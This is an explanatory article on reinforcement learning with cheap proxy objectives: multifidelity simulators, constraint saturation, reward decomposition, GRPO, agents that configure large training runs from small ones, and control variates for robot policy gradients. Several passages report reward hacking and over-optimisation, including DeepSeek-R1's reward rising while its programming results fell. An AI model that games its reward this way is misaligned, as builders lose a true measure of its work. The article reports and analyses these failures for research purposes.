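# Training on cheap proxy objectives to reach expensive target objectives

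## Proxy and target objectives, and two ways training on them fails

The target objective is the quantity that builders of an AI system want to improve, such as the range of a drone or the usefulness of an answer. Measuring it may require a test flight or a panel of human readers, and training can require millions of measurements, so builders often cannot afford to train on it. Instead, they train on a proxy objective, a quantity that is cheaper to measure and tends to move with the target, such as a result from a simplified simulation or a score from another model.

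The usual training method is reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over time. For a language model, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and an automatic checker or a second model supplies the reward.

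Suppose a company wants a delivery drone with the longest possible range. A policy proposes designs, each a choice of arm lengths, propellers and battery, and the target objective is the distance the finished drone flies on one charge. Building 100,000 drones to measure this is impractical, but the company can simulate them. Simulators differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce what the target measures. *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) gives almost this example. A simulator with aerodynamic drag has higher fidelity than one with only the simple laws of motion, and data from the real machine has higher fidelity than either. *Adaptive Learning of Design Strategies over Non-Hierarchical Multi-Fidelity Models via Policy Alignment* (Agrawal and McComb, 2024) trains policies to design drones with eight rotors. Its most computationally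 demanding model uses computational fluid dynamics, the detailed numerical simulation of airflow, while the less demanding ones use simplified physics or half-finished simulation runs.

The same simulator can be a proxy in one project and a target in another. For a team that never builds its drone, the fluid-dynamics simulation is the target, because the team will never have a better measurement of its designs.

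Let P(x) be the proxy score of a design x and T(x) its target score. Each evaluation of P uses c units of a budget B, and each evaluation of T uses C units, where C is far larger than c. The builders can run n evaluations of P and N of T as long as nc + NC ≤ B. If C is 10,000 times c, a budget that covers 100 evaluations of T could instead cover 50 of T and 500,000 of P. The builders want the policy whose designs have the highest average T, regardless of their P scores. When training on P raises T, this is called low-to-high fidelity transfer.

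*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) studies a stricter version of the problem. Training can use several simulators that differ in fidelity and in how much compute they need, but the total compute for simulation is capped. The only data from the true environment is a fixed set collected before training. The policy is still judged by its return in the true environment.

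How well P predicts T has to be measured, and the relation can be weak. *Panini* (2026), which presents a method for designing robot bodies, guides its whole search by how far each body moves under a fixed wave-like gait. This distance is meant to predict which bodies do best once a controller has learned to drive them. On 28 bodies, the rank correlation between distance under the fixed gait and performance with a learned controller (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.007. After a fix to the way limbs attach, a new catalogue of 31 bodies gave 0.35, with a p-value of 0.0501, which is still weak support for the proxy.

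How closely a proxy must match its target depends on how the builders use it. Khairy and Balaprakash note that ordinary transfer, in which training on the proxy gives training on the target a head start, assumes that the best achievable values in the two environments are close. Their method needs only correlation between the two. It runs both environments on matching cases and uses the proxy results to reduce noise in the target results. In the textbook form of this technique, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the original variance.

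### Over-optimisation and constraint saturation

A proxy can be accurate on average but wrong for some designs. As Agrawal and McComb point out, an airflow model that works well for smooth flow may misjudge designs whose shape makes the flow turbulent. Random designs may rarely have such shapes, but training pushes the policy toward designs with high P, whether they are good or the model overrates them. Past some point, further training can produce mainly overrated designs, so that P rises while T falls, which is called over-optimisation.

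*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes something close to it in the training of a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company had built a reward model, a second network that scores answers for helpfulness, from 66,000 pairs of answers. As training against the reward model continued, the reward rose but the reasoning model's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. The paper calls this reward hacking, the wider term for raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the intended task. A helpfulness score is not quite meant to measure contest programming, so the decline is evidence of damage to another ability DeepSeek wanted, not a direct measurement of lower helpfulness. Because the reward kept rising, the problem was visible only in a separate measurement.

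Constraint saturation is a different failure, and a better proxy does not fix it, because the policy is already trained on T or on a composite reward meant to express it. Such a reward typically combines conditions that the output must meet with a measure of how good the output is. Agrawal and McComb's drone reward, for example, has constraint and objective components. A constraint-saturating policy learns to meet the conditions, which is the easy part, but leaves its score on the objective roughly unchanged.

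Average reward can rise sharply while the feasible designs get no better. For example, suppose a design gets a reward of 0 if it is infeasible, say because it cannot take off. A feasible design gets 1 plus its improvement over the existing product, which is a number between 0 and 1. At the start of training, 20% of designs are feasible, with a mean improvement of 0.05, so the average reward is 0.20 × 1.05 = 0.21. At the end, 98% are feasible, but their mean improvement is still 0.05, so the average reward is 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.03. The reward has grown almost fivefold only because more designs are feasible, which is of little use to a company that already sells a feasible design.

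The policy stays with timid designs even though its reward could still rise from 1.03 to a maximum of 2, almost entirely through better designs. Suppose it tries bolder designs that improve on the product by 0.5 but are feasible only 60% of the time. Their average reward is 0.60 × 1.5 = 0.90, less than that of the timid designs, so training pushes the policy back. Yet if the company simply throws away infeasible designs, the bold ones give an average improvement of 0.30 per attempt, against 0.049 from the timid ones. The bold designs would have the higher average reward if they were feasible more than about 69% of the time, or if the company cut the bonus for feasibility from 1 to below about 0.66. The policy therefore gets stuck partly because the composite reward misstates what the company wants, and partly because the search has to cross a stretch of lower reward to reach better designs.

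### Reward decomposition

Builders can catch constraint saturation by recording each component of the reward separately, a practice known as reward decomposition. It starts by writing the reward as a weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ, and plotting a curve for each component over training. In the feasibility example, with both weights equal to 1, the numbers behind those curves are these:

| | Start | End |
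|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.21 | 1.03 |
| Part from feasibility | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Part from improvement, averaged over all designs | 0.01 | 0.049 |
| Mean improvement of feasible designs | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Of the 0.82 rise in average reward, 0.78 comes from feasibility. The remaining 0.04 comes from the improvement component, which grew almost fivefold only because more designs are feasible and so have any improvement to count. Plotted alone, that component would misleadingly look like a major success, so the curve to watch is the mean improvement among feasible designs, which is flat.

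The total is not enough to decide this, because a policy with 69% feasible designs and a mean improvement of 0.5 would also average about 1.03. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) points out that, in general, different combinations of rewards can have the same sum, which does not show how much each objective can still improve. A saturated component, meaning one near its maximum, may supply most of the reward even though the policy has little left to learn from it.

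Reporting the proxy and the target separately can also show that both improved. In *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (2025), a language model learns to assemble machines that move or throw things, and both the share of valid machines and the best simulation score rose during training. A rising maximum is weaker evidence than a rising mean, though, because a policy that produces more valid machines has more chances to get a high score. The paper also found that the trained model mostly refined one family of designs and rarely found a different strategy.

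Curves of this kind record the reward the policy has already collected. In tasks with many steps, builders can also estimate the reward it will go on to collect. A value function, written Q(s, a), gives the expected total of future rewards after action a in state s, usually with later rewards counting for less. Because expectations add, if the reward is a weighted sum of components, its value function is the same weighted sum of the components' value functions, Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₘQₘ, and a network can learn one value function per component.

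*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) does this for a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. The reward includes forward progress and a penalty for falling. In many early episodes the robot stood still, because the predicted value of the forward component was close to zero and the falling penalty dominated the choice of action. Random movement produces falls far more often than steps, so the policy learns about the penalty first. The group measured this dominance as "influence", which is roughly how far the preferred action shifts when one component is removed. A component can have a large value but almost no influence if that value is about the same whatever the robot does.

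In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues tested an earlier method of splitting the value function, which learns each component's value as if the agent would go on to pursue that component alone. In a small grid world, the resulting agent stopped directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ran out. The treasure value was learned as if the agent would later step up to the treasure, and the gold value as if it would later go to gold bars elsewhere. The total for waiting therefore included both rewards, whereas taking the treasure immediately would have ended the episode. The researchers' alternative updates every component on the assumption that the agent next takes the action with the highest total value.

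That work belongs to explainable reinforcement learning, the study of why trained agents act as they do. Its opening example is a racing agent that swerves. A single value cannot show whether the agent was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers split rewards in 2003 and 2017, but to speed up learning. Splitting them for explanation goes back to *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, in which Erwig, Fern and colleagues split the score of a simple game into a reward for each fruit and a penalty for lightning.

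More recently, researchers have used the method to write rewards as well as to explain agents. In Eureka, one of the systems that *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews, a language model writes reward functions for robots as code and receives statistics on each component after every round of training. The language model in *RF-Agent* (2026) also receives component values and success rates. When reward code returns only a total, *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a language model rewrite it to return the components.

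### Curricula over tasks and over rewards

Once the curves show a policy stuck on the easy part, one response is to change what it learns first. Curriculum learning means training in a planned order, and the term covers both schedules over tasks, which keep the reward fixed and move from easy problems to hard ones, and schedules over rewards, or reward curricula, which keep the tasks fixed, start with part of the reward and add the rest later. Only a reward curriculum changes the objective. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly lists curriculum learning among the ways to learn more efficiently and treats reward design separately.

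MacGlashan and colleagues trained the robot that stood still with a reward schedule, raising the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 over the course of training. The robot made significantly more forward progress in the early stages. The same algorithm eventually found a good policy without the schedule, so the schedule sped up learning but wasn't necessary for it. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) uses a reward schedule for models that locate things in medical images, and ties the schedule to the model's performance.

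*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained in an earlier stage on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and in a later stage on all kinds of tasks with learned preference rewards added. The later stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Such a schedule may work well, but because it changes both the tasks and the rewards, its results do not show which change made the difference.

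The partial reward used early in a reward curriculum is a proxy for the full reward, and it can mislead like any other proxy. The task also sometimes determines which part of the reward has to come first. Builders can measure how far a robot moves before it falls, so they can reward progress first and add penalties later. But a drone has no range to measure until it can take off, so feasibility has to come first.

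### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of the language models trained on such rewards learn through one algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. An answer then counts as good or bad relative to that prediction. GRPO does without the second network and compares answers with each other:

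1. Sample a group of answers to the same prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question and DeepSeek-R1 used 16.
2. Score every answer and subtract the group's mean score.
3. Divide by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Clipping removes the incentive to shift an answer's probability very far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model. Such penalties are also a standard guard against over-optimising a reward model.

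Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are right. The update is therefore largest when half the answers are right.

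Saturation can be quantified by the probability that a group is unanimous, pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt and G is the group size. If feasibility were the only reward in the drone example, groups of eight would be unanimous 17% of the time at the start, when p is 0.20, and 85% of the time at the end, when p is 0.98. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so provide no training signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses "saturated" in the same sense for a single problem once nearly every sampled answer is correct.

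Subtracting the mean is uncontroversial, but dividing by the spread is controversial because it enlarges the differences in groups whose rewards are nearly equal, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. On Big-Math, the division raises these prompts' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out. When the reward is a sum of several components, the standard recipe uses the mean and spread of the sum, so the advantage doesn't show which component produced it.

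## Agents that learn from small training runs to configure large ones

Before training a language model, developers have to choose how many layers it has, how far each update moves its weights (the learning rate), how much text goes into each update (the batch size), and which sources the text comes from. A single large run can take hundreds of GPU hours, so they can try only a few combinations of these settings at full scale. Small runs are a natural proxy because developers can try many more combinations on small models.

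*AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to configure expensive training runs. The agents, built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, practised on the results of cheap runs and then had between one and five trials to configure a more expensive one. The target objective is the result of the expensive run, and the proxy is the same kind of result from a cheaper run.

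### The lookup environment and its four tasks

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of trials, and even small training runs are too slow for that. The agents therefore practised in LLMConfig-Gym, a table of results from finished runs. When an agent proposes a combination of settings, the environment looks up the result within seconds. The table covers over a million GPU hours of runs, almost all from datasets other groups published. Guo and colleagues added about 4,000 GPU hours of their own GRPO runs.

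| Task | What the agent chooses | Practice runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Width, depth and layer shapes | Medium GPT-2-style models | Large GPT-2-style models, up to 1.55 billion parameters |
| Pretraining | Learning rate, batch size | 60 to 537 million parameters, 2 to 8 billion tokens of text | 215 to 537 million parameters, 20 to 100 billion tokens |
| GRPO tuning | Learning rate, batch size, weight of the drift penalty | 3-billion-parameter model, 256 exam questions | Same model, 768 or 1,536 maths problems |
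| Data mixture | Shares of 19 instruction datasets | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |

The test runs use fairly little compute by the standards of the field. In the pretraining task, the test models are no larger than the largest practice models but train on more text. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so these test runs use about 3 to 13 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive practice run. In the architecture task, some of the "measured" results are predictions from a small neural network, so the target is itself partly a proxy.

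Guo and colleagues sort the runs into low, medium and high fidelity. In each practice problem, the agent configures a medium-fidelity run, and its prompt lists the best settings from the low-fidelity runs. At test time, it configures a high-fidelity run, with the best medium-fidelity settings in the prompt. Each practice problem therefore requires the agent to move up one level of fidelity, as the test does.

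Copying the best settings from small runs can fail because the available settings change with scale. The medium architectures have widths of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the large ones have widths of 320, 640 or 1,280, so the best medium architecture isn't an option at the large scale. The best setting can also change when the options stay the same. For example, a learning rate that suits a small model can be too high for a larger one. Guo and colleagues tried copying as a baseline on the pretraining and GRPO tasks, where it is possible, and it did worse than their trained agent.

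### A reward that counts every trial

Let T be the number of trials, y₁ to y_T their results (higher is better), and y_best and y_worst the best and worst results in the table for that run. The reward is

R = −(T·y_best − (y₁ + … + y_T)) / (T·y_best − T·y_worst).

This is the negative of the average shortfall from the best result, as a share of the whole range. It applies only if all T proposals are valid and distinct. Otherwise the reward is −1, the worst possible.

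Suppose an agent has three trials. Its first proposal is the best in the table, but the other two fall short by 90% of the range, so its reward is −0.6. Another agent falls short by 10% every time and gets −0.1. Rewarding only the best trial would favour the first agent. Guo and colleagues wanted to avoid this because a single good proposal may be luck or may depend on details of one small run. Consistently good proposals are more likely to reflect something that carries over.

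The test score, however, counts only the best trial, so the reward differs from the target in form as well as in fidelity. The reward discourages risky trials that might find something better, even though a bad trial doesn't lower the test score as long as another one succeeds.

### Why reinforcement learning alone stalled

The test score, regret, is 0 if the agent's best trial equalled the best result among all the methods compared, and 1 if it equalled the worst. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter agent's average regret, and its valid and distinct proposals as shares of the trials allowed.

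| Training | Average regret | Valid | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.247 | 82.3% | 80.2% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.190 | 97.9% | 94.7% |
| Distillation alone | 0.144 | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.035 | 98.6% | 98.2% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the agent learned the rules of the task much better than it learned to choose well. Valid proposals rose almost to the level of the full method, but regret fell only about a quarter of the way from 0.247 to 0.035. This is a mild form of constraint saturation, since the main objective did improve.

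Guo and colleagues give two reasons. The agent explored close to its early guesses and chose settings that were better than their neighbours but not the best overall. It also lost track during long answers, which could run to 13,000 tokens, and repeated itself. Repetition seems to have been the smaller problem. One repeat spoils a whole attempt, so small differences in the repeat rate add up. If repeats were independent, a five-trial attempt would contain at least one 24% of the time after reinforcement learning alone and 18% of the time after distillation alone. That difference is probably too small to explain most of the gap in regret.

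Distillation, which trains a model to imitate chosen examples, showed the agent where the best settings were. For each practice problem, Guo and colleagues sampled 20 attempts and kept those that reached the best setting in the table. If all 20 failed, they cut off the most successful attempt near its end, gave the model the right answer and had it write a continuation that led there. The table already contained the best setting for every practice run, so the small experiments could provide worked solutions as well as rewards.

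Formatting errors were another obstacle. An architecture proposal must list a value for every layer, and one missing or extra value made it invalid. About 32% of rollouts (attempts sampled during training) got a reward of −1 because of format errors. The researchers then replaced each invalid proposal with the valid one that shared the longest stretch of text with it, which eliminated most of these failures. They report the effect on rewards, but not how much it lowered regret.

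### What the agent learned about learning rates

In the practice runs, the best learning rate was 0.00195 for a 268-million-parameter model and 0.00069 for a 429-million-parameter model. One test run trained a 537-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of text. Before its own training, the agent reasoned that more text needs a higher rate, ignored the size of the model, and chose 0.0055. After its training, the agent reasoned that larger models need lower rates and that more text allows slightly higher ones. It chose 0.00195, which improved the result by 0.67%.

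Guo and colleagues present this as the transfer of a trend, and the agent's written reasoning supports that interpretation. But 0.00195 is also the rate that had worked best at 268 million parameters, so the agent may have just remembered it. The architecture task gives clearer evidence. The trained agent chose a width of 512 during practice and 640 at test time, and no practice model had a width of 640. It scored 0.66 (lower is better), against 0.95 for the untrained agent, which chose the smallest width. However, the trained agent could have arrived at 640 through a rule as simple as "take the middle option".

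Two stress tests made the practice data worse. In the data-mixture task, Guo and colleagues kept only about 20% or 40% of the practice experiments. The new agent's regret rose but stayed below that of NAP, an older method that also learns from past experiments. In the GRPO task, the new agent's regret was about 0.02 with the full practice set, against 0.08 for NAP. When the researchers kept only practice runs whose best settings were the worst at test time, NAP's regret reached about 0.43. The new agent also got worse, but recovered once they mixed in less misleading runs. The recovery shows that the agent can use a mixture of good and bad evidence, but not that it can perform well when all the practice data are misleading.

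### The cost estimate and the missing comparison

Guo and colleagues estimated a 3.6-fold saving in GPU hours by extrapolating to 30 compute-intensive tasks. They had far fewer such tasks, so they multiplied the average GPU hours per task by 30 and compared the total with that of methods that start from scratch on each task. They describe the result as an illustration of how the approach scales, not a precise saving.

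Their formula puts the break-even point at M·E/(S·α) expensive tasks, where M is the number of practice tasks, E is the number of cheap runs per practice task, S is the number of expensive runs the trained agent saves per task, and α is the cost of an expensive run divided by that of a cheap one. With 10 practice tasks of 100 runs each, 10 expensive runs saved per task and a cost ratio of 20, the break-even point is 1,000/200 = 5 expensive tasks. The formula leaves out the cost of training the agent.

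A more basic limit is that no agent in the study trained on the large runs. The results therefore show that training on small runs works, but not that it matches or beats training on large ones. Testing this would have needed little extra compute, because the large-run results are already in the lookup table. But there are few of them to divide between training and testing. The pretraining task has five test runs, and the architecture and data-mixture tasks have one model size each.

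### Keeping the best setting in place

Builders can try to keep the best setting the same across scales instead of predicting how it changes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, credits the foundational work to Yang and colleagues, who introduced the maximal update parametrization, or µP, in 2021. µP adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the network's width so that training behaves similarly at every width. Builders can then tune the learning rate on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

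*σTransfer* (2026) tested this idea on the prior precision, which is how tightly a network's weights are assumed to cluster before it sees any data. Under the standard parametrization, the best value shifted by about 0.65 bits, or a factor of 1.6, each time the width doubled, with no sign of levelling off, but it converged under the µP-based method. In the same study, a narrow network selected which news articles to label for training a network 16 times as wide. The wide network's accuracy was only 0.0014 lower than when it selected the articles itself, which takes more compute.

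*αTransfer* (2026) found that the coefficients for merging several models into one can also be tuned on small models and applied to larger ones of the same family. It cites DoReMi, an earlier method in which a 280-million-parameter model set the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Small stand-ins for large models in post-training

Post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text, often includes reinforcement learning. Several groups have asked whether a small model can go through this stage in place of a large one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The large model began at 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while the small model scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Training the large model to imitate the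 small one lowered the large model's score to about 50%.

The group then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed. The large model writes its own answers, and each token in them gets the reward

r = log π_after − log π_before,

where the two terms are the log probabilities that the small model gives the token after and before its reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the large model near its starting point. With this reward it reached 63.1%.

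The reward has a theoretical basis. If reinforcement learning maximises a reward R minus β times a penalty for drift, the best policy is proportional to π_before·exp(R/β). The log ratio for a whole answer is then R/β minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The log ratio therefore ranks answers to a prompt in the same order as R, if training came close to this optimum.

Feng and colleagues also trained the large model directly. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps took about 320 hours, compared with 160 hours for the small model plus 4 hours on 8 GPUs for the transfer. Training the small model and then doing the transfer gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps.

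*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from 25 pairs of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The large models always outperformed their small teachers, but direct reinforcement learning worked better than learning from those teachers. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.9% on school and competition mathematics with the smallest teacher and the log-ratio reward. With a teacher of its own size, it scored 87.3%, about the same as with direct training. Feng and colleagues may have got a different result because they compared runs after equal numbers of steps, when their direct run may still have had room to improve.

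A teacher's own score was also a poor predictor of how well its student would do. A half-trained teacher with 3 billion parameters scored 66.0%, and its 7-billion-parameter student peaked at 73.8%. A fully trained teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scored 63.6%, but its student reached 77.5%.

The transferred reward can also be over-optimised. In the runs where Bao and colleagues saw accuracy fall late in training, the reward from the teacher kept rising. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes a weakness in the log ratio that may contribute to this. The ratio is the same whether a token's probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 or from 0.0002 to 0.0004, although the second change hardly affects what the small model writes. The paper's remedy is to ignore the points in an answer where the small model's predictions before and after training are nearly the same.

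Training a small proxy model first saves time only if builders reuse it for enough large models. In *Proxy OPD*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) transferred the changes from a trained 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one in 25 hours, about 15% of the 165 hours that direct training took. But training the small model for 500 steps had already taken 193 hours, since each step was only slightly faster than on the large one. The proxy method therefore takes longer than direct training for a single large model. It saves time from the second model onward, or from the fourth if the small model trains for 1,200 steps.

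It is unclear whether the 500-step version outperforms direct training. It averaged 47.5% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 44.5% for direct training, but in the paper's analysis of training budgets, direct training was ahead until the small model had trained for 1,200 steps.

A proxy model can be much weaker than the original if it is only used to find faults in the training process. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such proxies in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis*. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. They removed most of the sub-networks and checked whether deliberate faults, such as a loss of numerical precision, still produced the same symptoms. The symptoms matched in direction and timing but not in size. Removing 240 of the 256 sub-networks in each layer of DeepSeek-V3.2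 cut the resources needed for a training step by a factor of 33 and lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 95% to 58.5%. The group reproduced the precision fault on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the reduction in resources was about 55%.

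## Robots and flow controllers trained in cheap simulators

A physical robot can make only one attempt at a time, and a detailed simulator can be too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to copy the physics of an accurate driving simulator. The network ran at about 6,000 steps per second, compared with about 2 for the simulator. Training their policies for 150 million steps took about 7 hours in the network and would have taken more than two years in the simulator.

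Engineers can use a simulator in three ways. They can train the policy only in the simulator and then put it on the real machine. They can train on simulated and real data together. Or they can base every update on real data and use the simulator only to make the estimates less noisy. In many experiments, a second, more accurate simulator replaces the real machine.

The simplest pooling gives every step the same weight, so the plentiful simulated data dominate. Other methods correct the simulated data first. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* weights each simulated step by an estimate of how much more likely that step is in the true environment than in the simulator. In both cases the policy still learns partly from the simulator's rewards and physics, so any uncorrected error in them can bias the policy.

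### Control variates in policy gradients

Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, estimate how a small change to the policy would change its average reward. In REINFORCE, a classic method of this kind, each episode contributes

X = (1/T) Σ Gₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

where T is the number of steps and Gₜ is the total reward from step t onward. Training follows the gradient of the average X, which makes actions more likely when high rewards came after them. With only a few episodes, the average depends heavily on luck, such as an easy starting position.

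*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, Neary and colleagues, 2025) removes part of this luck with a control variate, a quantity that has a known mean and is correlated with the one being estimated. Khairy and Balaprakash had used the same technique to estimate values in problems small enough to list every state in a table. The 2025 method, multi-fidelity policy gradients, extends it to neural network policies.

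Each real episode is paired with a simulated one that has the same starting state and uses the same random numbers. A policy with continuous actions typically computes its action as a = m(s) + σ(s)·ω, where m is the average action, σ is the spread and ω is a random draw. Reusing ω makes the simulated action deviate from its average in the same way as the real one. The two episodes still differ because the physics differs, but their returns tend to be high or low together.

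Let X_h be the value from the real episode, X_l the value from its twin, and μ_l the mean of X_l. The corrected estimate is

Z = X_h − b(X_l − μ_l).

Suppose the real episodes average 12, their simulated twins average 9, and thousands of other simulated episodes average 5. The twins scored 4 above the simulated average, so the real episodes were probably lucky too. With b = 0.5, the corrected estimate is 12 − 0.5 × 4 = 10. If the simulator overstated every result by 100, both simulated averages would rise by 100 and the correction would stay the same.

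The correction adds no bias for any fixed b. Since μ_l is the mean of X_l,

E[Z] = E[X_h] − b(E[X_l] − μ_l) = E[X_h].

The variance is

Var(Z) = Var(X_h) − 2b Cov(X_h, X_l) + b² Var(X_l),

which is smallest at b = Cov(X_h, X_l)/Var(X_l). Substituting this value gives

Var(Z) = (1 − ρ²) Var(X_h),

where ρ is the correlation between X_h and X_l. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance, which is like having 2.8 times as many real episodes. A correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%, so a weakly related simulator hardly helps.

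In practice the simulated mean is itself an estimate. If m_h real episodes have twins and the simulated mean comes from m_l simulated episodes, including the twins, the variance of the average is Var(X_h)·[(1 − ρ²)/m_h + ρ²/m_l]. With ρ = 0.8, 36.6% of the variance remains with 100 simulated episodes per real one, and 68% remains with only two. The best b is also unknown, and a poor estimate of it can add noise. Training follows the gradient of X, but the formula applies to X itself, so the gradient's noise need not fall by exactly the same factor.

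Liu and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, REINFORCE with this estimate converges to a policy whose gradient in the real environment is zero. A worse simulator slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

### Benchmarks with wrong physics and a reversed reward

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". The standard simulator was the proxy, and the targets were versions of it with gravity or friction multiplied by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5. Each update could use only 100 steps of target data, plus up to 100 times as many proxy steps. The main comparison had 15 settings, with 20 training runs per method in each.

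On the hopper and the walker, the control variate significantly improved on training with target data alone in all eight settings where the physics differed by a factor of 2 or less. No other method was as consistent. Two of the others, DARC and PAR, reduce the reward for simulated steps that look unlikely under the target physics. They sometimes gained much more than the control variate, because a policy can learn far more from a good simulator than it can gain from noise reduction, but when they did worse than target data alone, they fell further below it. The table gives the number of collapses, meaning settings where a method's median final reward was less than half of what target data alone achieved.

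| Method | Collapses in 15 main settings | Collapses in 24 further settings |
|---|---|---|
| Control variate | 1 | 1 |
| PAR | 1 | 3 |
| DARC | 5 | 7 |
| Cheap simulator only | 5 | 8 |

PAR was the best method on the half-cheetah, where the proxy data tended to be harmful, but the researchers had to tune it separately for each robot. On the same robot, the control variate did about as well as target data alone. When gravity on the hopper was five times normal, the correlation fell to nearly zero and the control variate no longer helped. Its benefit also shrank when target data were plentiful, and was mostly negligible above 500 target steps per update.

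In another test, the hopper's reward in the proxy simulator was the negative of the true reward. An agent trained only there learned to end each episode as quickly as possible, and an agent trained only on target data made limited progress. An agent trained with the control variate did substantially better than either. The variance formula contains ρ², so a strong negative correlation is as useful as a strong positive one. When an episode scores high in the target environment, its paired episode in the proxy simulator scores low, so b becomes negative and the correction still removes variation due to chance.

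The test is less severe than it sounds because a reversed reward contains all the information in the true one. A reward unrelated to the task would give a correlation near zero and no benefit.

### A physical arm with four episodes per update

Many robot builders use PPO instead of REINFORCE, but simply swapping in PPO made the control variate unreliable. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, found that with PPO the control variate increased the variance in most updates, sometimes more than a thousandfold. Twin episodes drift apart over time, and one robot may fall while the other keeps walking. PPO also reuses each batch of data while the policy changes, so an estimate of b soon goes out of date.

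The new version restarts each simulated twin every 20 or 24 steps from a state recorded in the target environment. It keeps re-estimating b and turns off the correction when the correlation is too uncertain or the measured variance doesn't fall.

With the restarts, the estimate may no longer be exactly unbiased. The twins start from states that the real robot visited, while the simulated episodes that supply μ_l run without restarts. Their means can therefore differ, which makes b(E[X_l] − μ_l) nonzero. Liu and colleagues accept this possible bias because restarting all the simulated episodes from recorded states would leave some noise that no choice of b could remove.

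They first tested the method on a simulated humanoid and a simulated four-legged robot, on flat and rough ground, with four different amounts of accurate data. It beat PPO trained on accurate data alone in 14 of the 16 settings and was never distinguishably worse. On the hardest task, the humanoid on rough ground, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much accurate data at each of the three smallest amounts.

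Simple pooling was among the best methods on the four-legged robot, where policies trained only in the cheap simulator also worked well. On the humanoid, where policies trained only in the cheap simulator transferred poorly, pooling was either indistinguishable from training on accurate data alone or worse. Pooling is therefore a good choice when builders know the simulator is good enough, which is hard to know in advance.

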